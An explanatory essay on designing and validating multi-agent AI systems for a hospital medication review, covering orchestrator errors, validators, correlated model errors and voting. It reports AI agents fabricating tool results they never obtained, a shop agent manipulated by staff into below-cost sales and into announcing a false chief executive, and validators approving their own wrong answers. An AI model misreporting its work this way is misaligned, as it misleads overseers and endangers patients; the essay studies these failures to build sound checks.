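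An orchestrator's mistake can make every result for a patient wrong. Suppose a system produces 800 results a day, four for each of 200 patients, and each worker independently misunderstands its task for 1% of patients. On average, eight results a day are wrong, usually for eight different patients. Two or more wrong results for the same patient occur about once every eight days. If the workers make no such mistakes but the orchestrator misstates the purpose of the review for 1% of patients, there are still eight wrong results a day on average, but they are all four results for each of two patients. Those results may also agree with one another, which makes the error harder to notice.

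The workers do not see the full task, so they are badly placed to object. Content from a corrupted source can also acquire the orchestrator's authority if the orchestrator repeats it in a brief.

Starting a new orchestrator for each patient keeps a crash or a confused history from spreading to other patients. It doesn't protect against a fault in the model or the prompt, because every copy shares that fault. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could change the workers' behaviour unpredictably. So if the hospital edits one sentence in the orchestrator's prompt, it also has to retest the unchanged dosing worker.

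The hospital can make it easier for workers to object by having software add the doctor's original request to every brief, with the patient's name removed where a worker doesn't need it. A worker could then return a task if the brief doesn't match the request. Such objections should also go to the pharmacist, because otherwise the orchestrator alone would decide whether its own brief was wrong.

Anthropic's toolkit permits copying the orchestrator's whole conversation to a worker. This would give the worker a fuller view, but it would also pass on every wrong assumption the orchestrator had already made. A worker given only the short request is probably better able to object.

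### An experiment with hidden orchestrators

In some systems the workers do not know that an orchestrator exists. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested whether this affects them, using 365 runs with five agents each. All agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one arrangement, an agent was the team's known leader and shared summaries of the discussion under its own name. In another, a hidden agent edited messages, which the other agents received as system notices that team policy had changed. The other agents' prompts called them equal team members. The third arrangement had no leader. Fukui also varied the ethical instructions, giving the agents either none or a long list of principles with a procedure for checking each response.

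In 180 runs, the agents took part in a role-play in which an automated facility made increasingly coercive demands of its residents, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into freezing weather. In the other 185, they reviewed a specification for health software. In 125 of these reviews, the specification contained three planted errors: a contradiction, a security flaw and a privacy setting that was hard to find.

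For the role-play, Fukui calculated a "dissociation index", borrowing a psychiatric term for detachment from one's own thoughts or surroundings:

D = z(private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Each z is the distance from the average of all runs, in standard deviations. Private monologue is the share of actions in which an agent wrote text that only the researcher could read, and the other two terms are keyword counts.

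With the long ethical instructions, D averaged 0.65 under the hidden orchestrator, −0.34 under the visible leader and −0.08 without a leader. The difference between hidden and visible was about one standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.975, 95% CI 0.481 to 1.548). In the specification review, all 125 teams that received a flawed document were scored as detecting at least one error, regardless of how they were organized. Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration distorts the agents' internal states in a way that output tests would miss.

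The data only weakly support this conclusion. The paper's averages by role suggest that D rose mainly because of private monologue. Protective words were slightly less common under the hidden orchestrator than under the visible leader (about 141 per run compared with 150), and sexual words hardly differed. But the hidden orchestrator had an obvious reason to write privately, because its prompt told it that members would not directly see its statements. Monologue made up 43.7% of its actions, compared with 21.5% for the visible leader, and this accounts for about half of the difference between the teams. The prompt doesn't explain why the workers' share of monologue also rose, from 5.4% to 11.2%.

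The index is also a questionable measure of dissociation. It counts protective words as a sign of the problem, although the paper's title presents their suppression as the danger. Fukui acknowledges that no systematic human check has shown that the keywords measure what they are supposed to. A count of words and private messages also can't establish that a language model has any inner state.

The perfect detection rate is also hard to interpret. Fukui scored detection by keywords, which also appeared in the output of all 60 teams that reviewed a clean document. Reviews of flawed documents contained more keywords (46.2 per run, compared with 24.6 for clean ones), so the teams probably did find the errors. But because every team passed, the test cannot show whether some arrangements work less well than others. Fukui also measured the index and the detection rate on different tasks, so the study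 did not show that any team was both "dissociated" and accurate.

Fukui registered the study on 15 March 2026, one day after collecting the role-play data, although the paper states that the analysis began only after registration. None of the registered hypotheses covered the largest difference, which was between the hidden orchestrator and its own workers. The only other model tested was Llama 3.3 70B, in 26 pilot runs of the specification review. Its detection rate fell from 89% to 62% and then 11% over three rounds. Fukui attributes the fall to the multi-agent setting, but these runs did not compare hidden and visible orchestrators.

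A coercive role-play has little in common with a medication review, so the study gives the hospital no reason to expect worse doses from a hidden orchestrator. Fukui's advice to avoid hidden orchestrators in safety-critical systems is still sensible because it takes almost no effort to follow. If every change to a brief is labelled with the orchestrator's name, an investigator can see where the change came from.

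### A manager for an AI shopkeeper

*Project Vend* is a more practical test of whether one agent can restrain another. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone, lost money and let staff talk it into selling goods far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, received reports through a shared channel and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

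After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop all of the revenue involved, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money despite its manager.

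These figures can't isolate the manager's effect. Anthropic also introduced newer models, better tools and new instructions during the second phase, and its staff gradually lost interest in pressing Claudius for deals. Some of the fall in discounts may be due to these changes.

The manager restrained the behaviour its designers had worried about, but the shop lost money through refunds instead. Something similar could happen at the hospital. Suppose it tells its orchestrator to reject results with too many warnings. The number of warnings would fall, but the workers might put the same material into general comments, where the pharmacist is less likely to read it. To know whether the orchestrator is helping, the hospital has to measure the harm itself, not only the behaviour it told the orchestrator to reduce.

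Other failures involved both agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and the manager was enthusiastic, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The two agents also sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. This problem affects any validator too.

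The manager's authority also depended partly on what Claudius accepted as true. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted for one option. Claudius then announced that a human employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to reinstate the manager. The hospital's release program cannot be persuaded in this way.

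According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure. Before quoting a price or delivery time, it had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles. Claudius still couldn't make payments itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

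This evidence comes from one shop without a control group, and the company that makes the model wrote the account. Still, the developer is fairly credible when it says its own manager agent may have been a hindrance. For the hospital, requiring the dosing worker to look up the latest creatinine before proposing a dose seems more promising than adding a senior agent to demand accuracy.

### Layers with separate duties

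*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for hierarchy, using agents organised like a company. Three executive agents plan the work and decide how much effort it needs. Below them, one agent drafts an answer, a reviewer checks it and a specialist may help with difficult parts. Two more agents then produce the final answer and check its format. The paper compares this hierarchy with a single agent and with a flat arrangement in which nearly all the same agents work as peers.

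The experiments used three models and three sets of questions about written passages. The scores below are accuracy for MuSR and F1 for the other two sets, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Model | One agent | Flat | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
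| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

The hierarchy beat the flat arrangement in seven of nine cases and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens, because fewer agents took part in each discussion. It beat the single agent every time, but used 4 to 22 times as many tokens. The flat arrangement did better with two of the three models on MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. Open discussion may help more when the evidence is scattered through a story, but the study did not test this.

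SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so the correct response is to give no answer. The single agent never withheld an answer to these questions, and the flat arrangement did so at most 3% of the time. The hierarchy withheld an answer to 14% to 40% of them, depending on its settings. This improvement is valuable in a hospital, where a missing answer is usually safer than an invented one. But even the best setting answered about 60% of these unanswerable questions.

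The single agent scored low and never withheld an answer, so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap. Wang and colleagues report smaller improvements on multiple-choice tests. They also warn that a false claim by one agent can survive the review and spread through later discussion.

Comparing OrgAgent with the shop suggests that an agent's specific duties matter more than its rank. Claudius's manager had broad authority and ran on the same model as Claudius, and it approved most requests. OrgAgent's layers also ran on one model at a time, but each agent had a narrower job, and the reviewer's job was to find faults in a particular draft. The comparison is loose because the shop's customers actively tried to exploit it, while nobody was trying to mislead OrgAgent.

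OrgAgent's tests measured answers to questions, so they don't show whether its executives could restrain a worker that was misusing a tool. The job titles can also mislead a buyer, because the agent called the chief compliance officer checks only that the final answer has the required structure. In the medication review, it would approve either 5 mg or 2.5 mg of apixaban if the answer was structured correctly.

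## Placing checks between the agents

Suppose the dosing worker bases the 82-year-old woman's apixaban dose on her creatinine of 98 from the spring instead of this morning's 160. It proposes 5 mg twice a day, although she needs 2.5 mg. Whether the validator stops this dose depends on the kind of check the hospital has chosen.

### What each kind of check can catch

| Kind of check | What it does | Does it stop the 5 mg dose? | What it misses |
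|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Tests whether the result has the required fields, units and number of rows | No, because "5 mg twice a day" is a valid entry | Any wrong value in the right form |
| Recalculation | Repeats the calculation with the worker's inputs | No, because 5 mg is correct for a creatinine of 98 | Wrong inputs |
| Comparison with the source | Looks up the value in the record | Only if it looks for the latest value, since 98 is in the record too | Errors in the record itself |
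| Rules | Applies conditions that staff wrote beforehand, such as "no creatinine older than 24 hours" | Yes, if somebody wrote that rule | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Model as judge | Asks a language model whether the result is right | Perhaps, if it sees the record and notices the date | Plausible errors, and errors it shares with the worker |

Ordinary programs can do everything in this table except the judging, and they give the same result each time for the same input. But a model can flag a problem nobody anticipated, such as the possible link between the woman's ibuprofen and her raised creatinine.

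Models are worst at catching errors that look plausible. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in material for financial reports and asked four models to find them without the company filings. The models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, which often looked odd, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. Similarly, a judge without the patient's record would probably notice an apixaban dose of 50 mg but would have no reason to question a wrong entry of 5 mg, which is the usual dose.

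People and models both find omissions hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested them on flawed chains of reasoning, and missing premises were harder for both to detect than contradictions or fabrications. A program does better if it has something to count, such as the drugs in the hospital's prescribing system.

References should be looked up, because a model that checks them can miss invented ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that verify citations, 30 fabricated entries got past two models, and the paper suggests that such entries may need checking against an outside database. The hospital's software can search its guideline library for every passage the guideline worker cites.

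### Well-formed calls with the wrong argument

A format check takes little effort, and people easily overestimate how much it catches. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested what happens when a tool call has the right form but the wrong content. Agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In some runs, software replaced one argument of the agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's number, a related drug or a date 180 days away. The tool accepted the call and returned data for the wrong patient or date. Gurram paired 1,085 of these runs with unaltered runs of the same model on the same task.

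A program then scored all the runs by checking whether the agent had called the right tools with the right arguments, whether any changes it made to the calendar or orders were correct, and whether the tools' output supported the values in its answer. By this measure, the wrong argument raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models judged the same pairs by majority vote and found a rise of only 2.5 points, from 67.2% to 69.7%, which could be due to chance.

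The judges compared each answer with a stored reference that described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but contained no temperature. The result therefore reflects the evidence the judges had more than their ability. Three human annotators with the same references had the same difficulty. They disagreed with the program on 18 runs, and the correct tool output supported the program in 16 of them and the annotators in none.

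The program also caught agents that reported results without running any tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in 51% of the unaltered runs that the program could score. A crude text match with the references accepted 63.4% of its answers, while the program accepted 5.6%. Much of the problem came from the test software, which ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if it had requested a tool call in the same message. A hospital's own software could have the same fault, so the hospital's validator should read the list of tool calls and refuse any dose for which the worker made no successful laboratory lookup under this patient's number.

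### How many errors get past the validator

A short formula shows how much a validator can achieve. Let p be the chance that a worker's result contains an error, and d the chance that the validator detects the error. An error gets through with probability p(1 − d), so a result is free of errors after the check with probability 1 − p(1 − d). For a case with n workers, all the results are free of errors with probability (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. The chance that at least one error survives is therefore

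1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

The formula assumes that the workers make errors independently and that every detected error is repaired correctly. The table applies it to the hospital's four workers, each of which gets 5% of its results wrong. A "blind spot" is a set of errors that a validator never catches.

| Validation | Share of errors missed | Cases with a surviving error | Patients per day |
|---|---|---|---|
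| None | 100% | 18.5% | 37 |
| One validator that catches 80% of all errors | 20% | 3.9% | 8 |
| One validator, blind to 40% of errors, that catches 80% of the rest | 52% | 10.0% | 20 |
| Two such validators with the same blind spot | 42.4% | 8.2% | 16 |
| Two such validators with unrelated blind spots | 27% | 5.3% | 11 |

The blind spot raises the number of patients with an error from 8 to 20. Adding a copy of the validator helps only four of them, because the copy also misses everything in the 40% blind spot. Even an unlimited number of copies would leave 7.8% of cases with an error. Adding a validator with an unrelated blind spot instead helps nine patients, although on its own it is no better than the copy.

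Real validators are seldom completely blind to one error and equally good at catching all others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets the chance of a miss vary from error to error. If a check passes a wrong result with average probability a, and ρ is the correlation between two such checks, both pass it with probability

a² + ρ × a(1 − a)

With a = 30% and ρ = 0.3, this is 15.3%, compared with 9% for independent checks. The gap widens with every further check, because the errors that get past the first checks are the ones this kind of check tends to miss. In Han's example, half the answers are correct before checking, and after five checks 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong. Assuming independence would give 0.24%, about a twentieth of that. These figures come from calculations and simulated data, so they show how the error from assuming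 independence grows, but not how large ρ is in a hospital.

The hospital can estimate ρ by taking a set of results it knows are wrong and running the validator twice on each. Han argues that these results must be the workers' own mistakes, because errors that a person invents for the test may be much easier for the validator to catch.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The 40% in the table is invented, but measurements from other fields suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with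 12.7% at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that replaces a weak validator with a strong one will probably catch more errors, but those that remain may be errors that both the validator and the workers tend to make.

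Consulting more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

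Checking an answer is a slightly different task from answering the same question. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested checking directly, using six small open models and questions about medical images. As validators, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even though they couldn't see which model had written it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias within model families, and the more alike two models were, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other.

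Jin and colleagues had a validator solve problems afresh without seeing the original answers, which they knew to be wrong, and 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Asking a copy of the model that had seen neither answer for a single observation that would settle the matter worked better. For the woman on apixaban, the question would be "What is her latest creatinine, and when was it measured?" instead of "Is 5 mg right?". A program can then compare the reply with the value the dosing worker used.

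### A different model or different evidence

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 documents and pieces of code containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written all of them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Claude.

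The gain may not have come from the difference between the models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found fewer errors than the mixed pair, but not significantly fewer, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. Song also discarded one set of earlier reviews because its origin was uncertain. The mixed pair still missed 43.3% of the errors.

Singh and Pawar's counts suggest that giving a second checker different evidence helps more than using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 planted numbers and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 23 of the same numbers, but they missed 45. Singh and Pawar also paired GPT-4o, which judged by plausibility, with a program that compared the numbers with reference values. GPT-4o missed 28% of the planted numbers and the program missed 28 of them. Both missed about eight of the same numbers, as expected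 if their misses were unrelated.

Eight is a small number, and the program already had the correct figures, which a hospital can't always provide. The result still makes sense, because two models that judge plausibility both tend to pass a plausible wrong number, while a program that looks the number up doesn't rely on plausibility. For the hospital, a laboratory lookup is therefore a better second check on a dose than another model.

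### Checking before the next agent starts

Singh and Pawar also studied where to put the checks. Their system had four agents in sequence. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it for consistency without seeing the filings. For each of 140 questions, the researchers altered some figures, typically two or three, immediately after the first agent extracted them. They changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40%.

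In one example, a cost of $63.1 billion became $71.2 billion. The second agent calculated an increase of 8.3% from the wrong figure, the third explained the increase by supply problems, and the fourth praised the sound reasoning. In the hospital, the agents could turn the creatinine of 98 into a dose of 5 mg and then into the sentence "kidney function is stable, continue apixaban", which contains no number for a program to look up.

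Errors became harder to detect at each step. GPT-4o found 72.0% of them after the first agent and 50.9% after the fourth, while the comparison with reference values fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. By the end, the two checks had also begun to miss the same errors. Both missed 82 of them, when about 56 would be expected if their misses were unrelated.

The main experiment used the comparison program as a gate after each of the first three agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. When the program found a wrong figure, it marked the error and gave the next agent a replacement. Another version of the system had the same check only at the end, and a third had none.

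| | No check | Check at the end | Gates between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

The gates clearly worked, but comparing them with the final check, which gained only 2.3 points, is unfair. No agent ran after that check to correct any errors it detected. In the earlier test, the same kind of program still found two thirds of the errors at that stage. A final check that could send a report back might do far better, but the study did not try one.

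The first gate caught 75.4% of the planted errors and all three together caught 76.9%, a difference of about five errors. The gates used the same method, so the other two missed nearly all the errors that the first one missed. If their misses had been unrelated, the three together would have caught 89%.

Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the first gate is worth more than the others combined holds for finding errors but not for removing them. After the first gate, 70.2% of the errors still appeared in the second agent's output, compared with 92.2% without checks, though some of these may have been mentions of the wrong figure alongside the correct one. After the second gate, the share was 24.6%, compared with 65.9% without checks. The second gate found few new errors, but it seems to have made the agents apply corrections they had already received.

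The third gate also looks weaker than it was, because its 10.7% catch rate is apparently a share of all the planted errors. Only about a quarter of those errors were still in the text when it ran, so it caught over 40% of the ones that remained.

In 32.7% of the cases that the gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the correct one. In a medication review, this would leave a dose out. If the hospital's validator caught 80% of errors and a third of its catches ended this way, 8.9% of patients would have a wrong or missing result, or 18 a day instead of 8. Ordinary code could solve this by inserting the correct value wherever the record contains one, so the repair wouldn't depend on an agent following an instruction.

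The percentages are specific to this experiment, since financial figures have exact reference values, the researchers did not test alterations below 15%, and the agents ran in one fixed sequence. The lesson for the hospital is to check a value before another agent draws a conclusion from it.

### Rejecting, repairing and escalating

When a result fails a check, the system can reject it, return it to the worker for repair or escalate it to the pharmacist. Rejection suits results that the review can do without, such as a passage from the wrong guideline. Repair suits faults that the validator can state exactly, such as eight missing rows in a table of interactions. The system must escalate faults that the worker cannot fix, such as two laboratories reporting different creatinine values for the same morning.

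Repair can fail even if the validator keeps trying. Jin and colleagues let a model answer a question about an image, check its own answer and revise it over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that began wrong ended up corrected, while 66.9% to 96.0% ended up wrong but accepted. Once the model had approved a wrong answer, that approval became a reason to keep it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that recovery often turns into repeated attempts without real revision. The hospital should allow one repair, with the fault and its source stated in the new brief, and then escalate.

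A validator also rejects some correct results. Suppose the hospital's validator catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct results. Of the day's 800 results, 40 are wrong and 760 are correct. It rejects 32 wrong results and 38 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections are false alarms. A stricter setting might catch 90% of errors and reject 15% of correct results. That would stop four more errors a day but add 76 false alarms, or 19 for each additional error stopped. Those false alarms are worth accepting to catch a possibly fatal combination of drugs, but not to catch a minor error such as a missing comma.

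A check that works well on difficult questions can work poorly when most answers are already correct. The single-observation check in Jin and colleagues' study overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that a validator had accepted and 12.1% of the correct ones. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong, so the check was worthwhile there, catching 2,809 errors and overturning 1,064 correct answers. At the same rates, it would catch about 10 errors in the hospital's 800 results and overturn 92 correct results. A program that reads the laboratory value directly should raise far fewer false alarms.

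Singh and Pawar report a false-positive rate of 0.4% for their gates, or one in 266. But 266 is also the number of planted errors the gates caught, so the rate apparently doesn't measure how often the gates would reject correct numbers in ordinary work.

Any check that withholds enough results will let fewer errors through, even if it picks the results at random. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It withheld a third of GPT-4o-mini's answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8% when scored by a crude text match. But the monitor did worse than random selection when answers were scored by a program that had the correct tool output. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of the 186 withheld tasks wrongly, while a random choice of 186 tasks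 would have included about 130 wrong answers.

Adding validators in sequence multiplies the false alarms, and in Han's model it can even make the accepted results worse. If some wrong results pass every check while nearly every correct one has some chance of failing, a long enough sequence removes correct results faster than wrong ones. In one of his examples, a single check accepts 67% of correct results and only 30% of wrong ones, so the first check improves the accepted results, but adding more eventually makes them worse.

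### When a validator gives no verdict

A validator may fail to give a verdict because the model is unavailable or the software can't read its reply. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that treated such failures as rejections. The system searched for a proof of an open problem about sending messages over unreliable channels. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed each claimed proof, and the system accepted a proof only if all three approved.

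Twelve attempts reached the reviewers. In ten of them, the Anthropic model's reply was unreadable or the call ended in an error, and the software recorded this as a vote against the proof. That made acceptance impossible, whatever the proof contained. The runs finished normally, and the records looked the same as if all the reviewers had found the proofs wrong.

Together, the two rules made a validator that could only reject, although each was reasonable by itself. A system should not accept a proof that a reviewer failed to check, and requiring unanimity is cautious. In the hospital, the same fault would send correct results back to workers, who might then change them to satisfy an objection nobody had made.

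Counting a failed call as a review that found no errors is a worse mistake. Song found 14 such cases in the data and removed them. A hospital that made this mistake would approve unchecked doses. Its software needs a third outcome, "no verdict", for failed calls. It should then run the check again and, if it still gets no answer, send the case to the pharmacist with a note that the check did not take place.

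The disagreements in Xu and colleagues' system were useful. In three cases the Google model approved a claimed solution that the OpenAI model rejected, so a system with only the Google model as reviewer would have announced all three. No expert has judged these proofs. The study also can't show whether a different model was necessary, since another review by the same model might have found the faults too.

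The reviews did another kind of harm by adding misleading statements to the system's library of useful intermediate results. Of the 93 results the system added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. Some of these statements held only under an assumption that the reviewer was about to refute, but the library stored them as facts. Of 1,469 answers that agents later received from the library, 174 cited at least one of these statements, although the study did not measure whether this led to further errors. Similarly, the validator in the medication review might explain a rejection by writing that 5 mg would be correct for a creatinine of 98. If the orchestrator copies that sentence into the next brief without its context, it reads like a recommendation. The software should always label such reasons as reasons for a rejection when it passes them on.

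### The checks in the medication review

The hospital can now choose a check for each result. Wherever possible, it uses a program that looks something up, and it runs the check before another agent builds on the result.

| Result | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | A program compares the drug list with the prescribing system, and each value and date with the record | It inserts the recorded value; contradictory records go to the pharmacist |
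| Doses | A program confirms that the worker used the latest creatinine, then recalculates the dose where a fixed rule exists | One repair, then the pharmacist |
| Interactions | A program counts the pairs and looks up each one in the drug database | The worker supplies the missing pairs; conflicts go to the pharmacist |
| Guideline passages | A program finds the passage in the library and checks the date of the edition | The worker searches again once; otherwise the review continues without the passage and says so |
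| Draft recommendation | A program compares every drug and dose with the accepted results; a model from another developer looks for missed connections | One new draft, then the pharmacist |

For the woman on apixaban, the dose check stops the 5 mg proposal because the worker did not use her latest creatinine. The check requires no medical judgement and would work equally well if every model in the system rated 5 mg as plausible.

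The language model reviews only the draft, because checking it involves a question too open for a program. It needs access to the record as well as the workers' results to find omissions. Reviewing only the 200 drafts also eases the validation bottleneck. At 90 seconds each, the drafts take 5 hours a day to review, while all 800 results would take 20.

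## Combining the workers' answers

A 66-year-old woman takes methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. She has a urinary infection, and the ward doctor wants to send her home on trimethoprim, an antibiotic. The extraction worker finds no trimethoprim allergy in her record. The dosing worker confirms that 200 mg twice a day suits her kidney function, and the guideline worker finds that trimethoprim is a usual treatment. The interactions worker reports that trimethoprim and methotrexate together can stop the bone marrow from producing blood cells, which can be fatal.

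All four results are correct and would pass the hospital's checks. If the orchestrator counts them as votes, it will approve trimethoprim by three to one, and the woman will go home with a dangerous combination of drugs. A vote makes no sense here because the four workers answered different questions. The absence of an allergy is no evidence against an interaction, so the three approvals don't weaken the warning.

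### How correct results produce a wrong answer

An orchestrator that writes prose can also lose the warning. For example, its draft might say that trimethoprim is appropriate "with attention to her other medication", which reads well but hides a contradiction between two workers' answers.

The same draft could go wrong in less obvious ways. The extraction worker noted that it could not read two scanned letters, but the draft says she has no allergies without that caveat. The dosing worker assumed a seven-day course, and the draft supports it with a guideline passage about three-day courses. The draft also claims that two sources support the dose, although the dose calculator takes its rules from the same guideline the guideline worker quoted.

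Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, measured how often such failures occur. They ran six medical multi-agent systems on questions about texts and images, and a language model audited 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure. In 5.11% of cases, the system dropped a correct minority view in favour of a wrong majority. In 5.48%, it neglected a contradiction. In one such case, three specialist agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their reports described the differences as variations in terminology.

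The first figure understates the danger to a correct minority because it is a share of all cases, including those with no such minority. The rate was 3.75% at the first synthesis and 17% to 19% in later rounds. Cases that need another round are probably harder, so the rise doesn't prove that further discussion caused the failures. The auditor also made mistakes. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 reported failures they reviewed.

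### Five ways to combine results

| Method | How it works | What happens to the methotrexate warning |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Software places the results one after another | It survives, but the pharmacist has to find it and resolve the conflict |
| Voting | Software counts the verdicts | It loses by three to one |
| Weighted merging | Some workers' verdicts count for more | It wins only if the interactions worker outweighs the other three together |
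| Debate | Workers read each other's answers and revise their own | The interactions worker may persuade the others or give in |
| Free synthesis | The orchestrator reads everything and writes an answer | The orchestrator may recognise that it decides the matter, or may soften it |

Concatenating the workers' answers loses the least information but leaves the reader the most work. Weighted merging would require the hospital to know which worker to trust on which question. Kohli tested established weighting methods on panels of nine models. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

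An agent's job title can also informally give its answer more weight. In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, two specialist agents agreed on one reading of a pelvic scan, but the system adopted the different answer of the agent labelled as a radiologist. The auditor found this kind of deference, without a check of the evidence, in 28.76% of cases.

### The arithmetic of voting

Voting is better suited to several agents that answer the same question. Suppose five agents each work out the woman's dose, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. A wrong majority needs at least three wrong answers. If the wrong agents all agree with each other, which is the worst case, its probability is

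10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four agents are wrong. Across the hospital's 800 results a day, voting would cut the number of wrong results from 40 to about one.

The calculation fails if the agents share errors, for example because they all read the outdated creatinine. In a simple model, the agents act as one in a share ρ of cases and independently in the rest. The chance of a wrong majority is then

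ρ × 0.05 + (1 − ρ) × 0.00116

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Wrong majority, 5 agents | Wrong majority, 13 agents | Wrong results per day, 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% | 4 |
| 0.39 | 2.02% | 1.95% | 16 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 40 |

The value 0.39 is the average Kohli measured across nine models. At that level, increasing the number of agents from five to 13 barely helps, because the extra agents remove only independent errors.

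According to *Odds Law* (2026), the error rate with unlimited voters equals the share of cases in which a common cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the common cause never has an effect that strong, adding voters still reduces error, but slowly.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the correlation on practical checks. They had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items four times each. The items included factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems and computer programs. Repeated answers from one model were nearly copies, with a median correlation of 1.00. For openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6. These are correlations between hypothetical scores behind each vote, so they aren't directly comparable with Kohli's figure. For an unlimited number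 of voters with accuracy p, Li and Hai's formula gives an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 95% and ρ = 0.6, this is about 1.7%, or roughly 15 times the error that five independent agents would have.

Giving one model different prompts may not make its answers independent either. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), giving each attempt at a mathematical problem its own strategy did not solve this. Several related models can also outvote a single unrelated one, so *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes voting first within each model family and then among the families.

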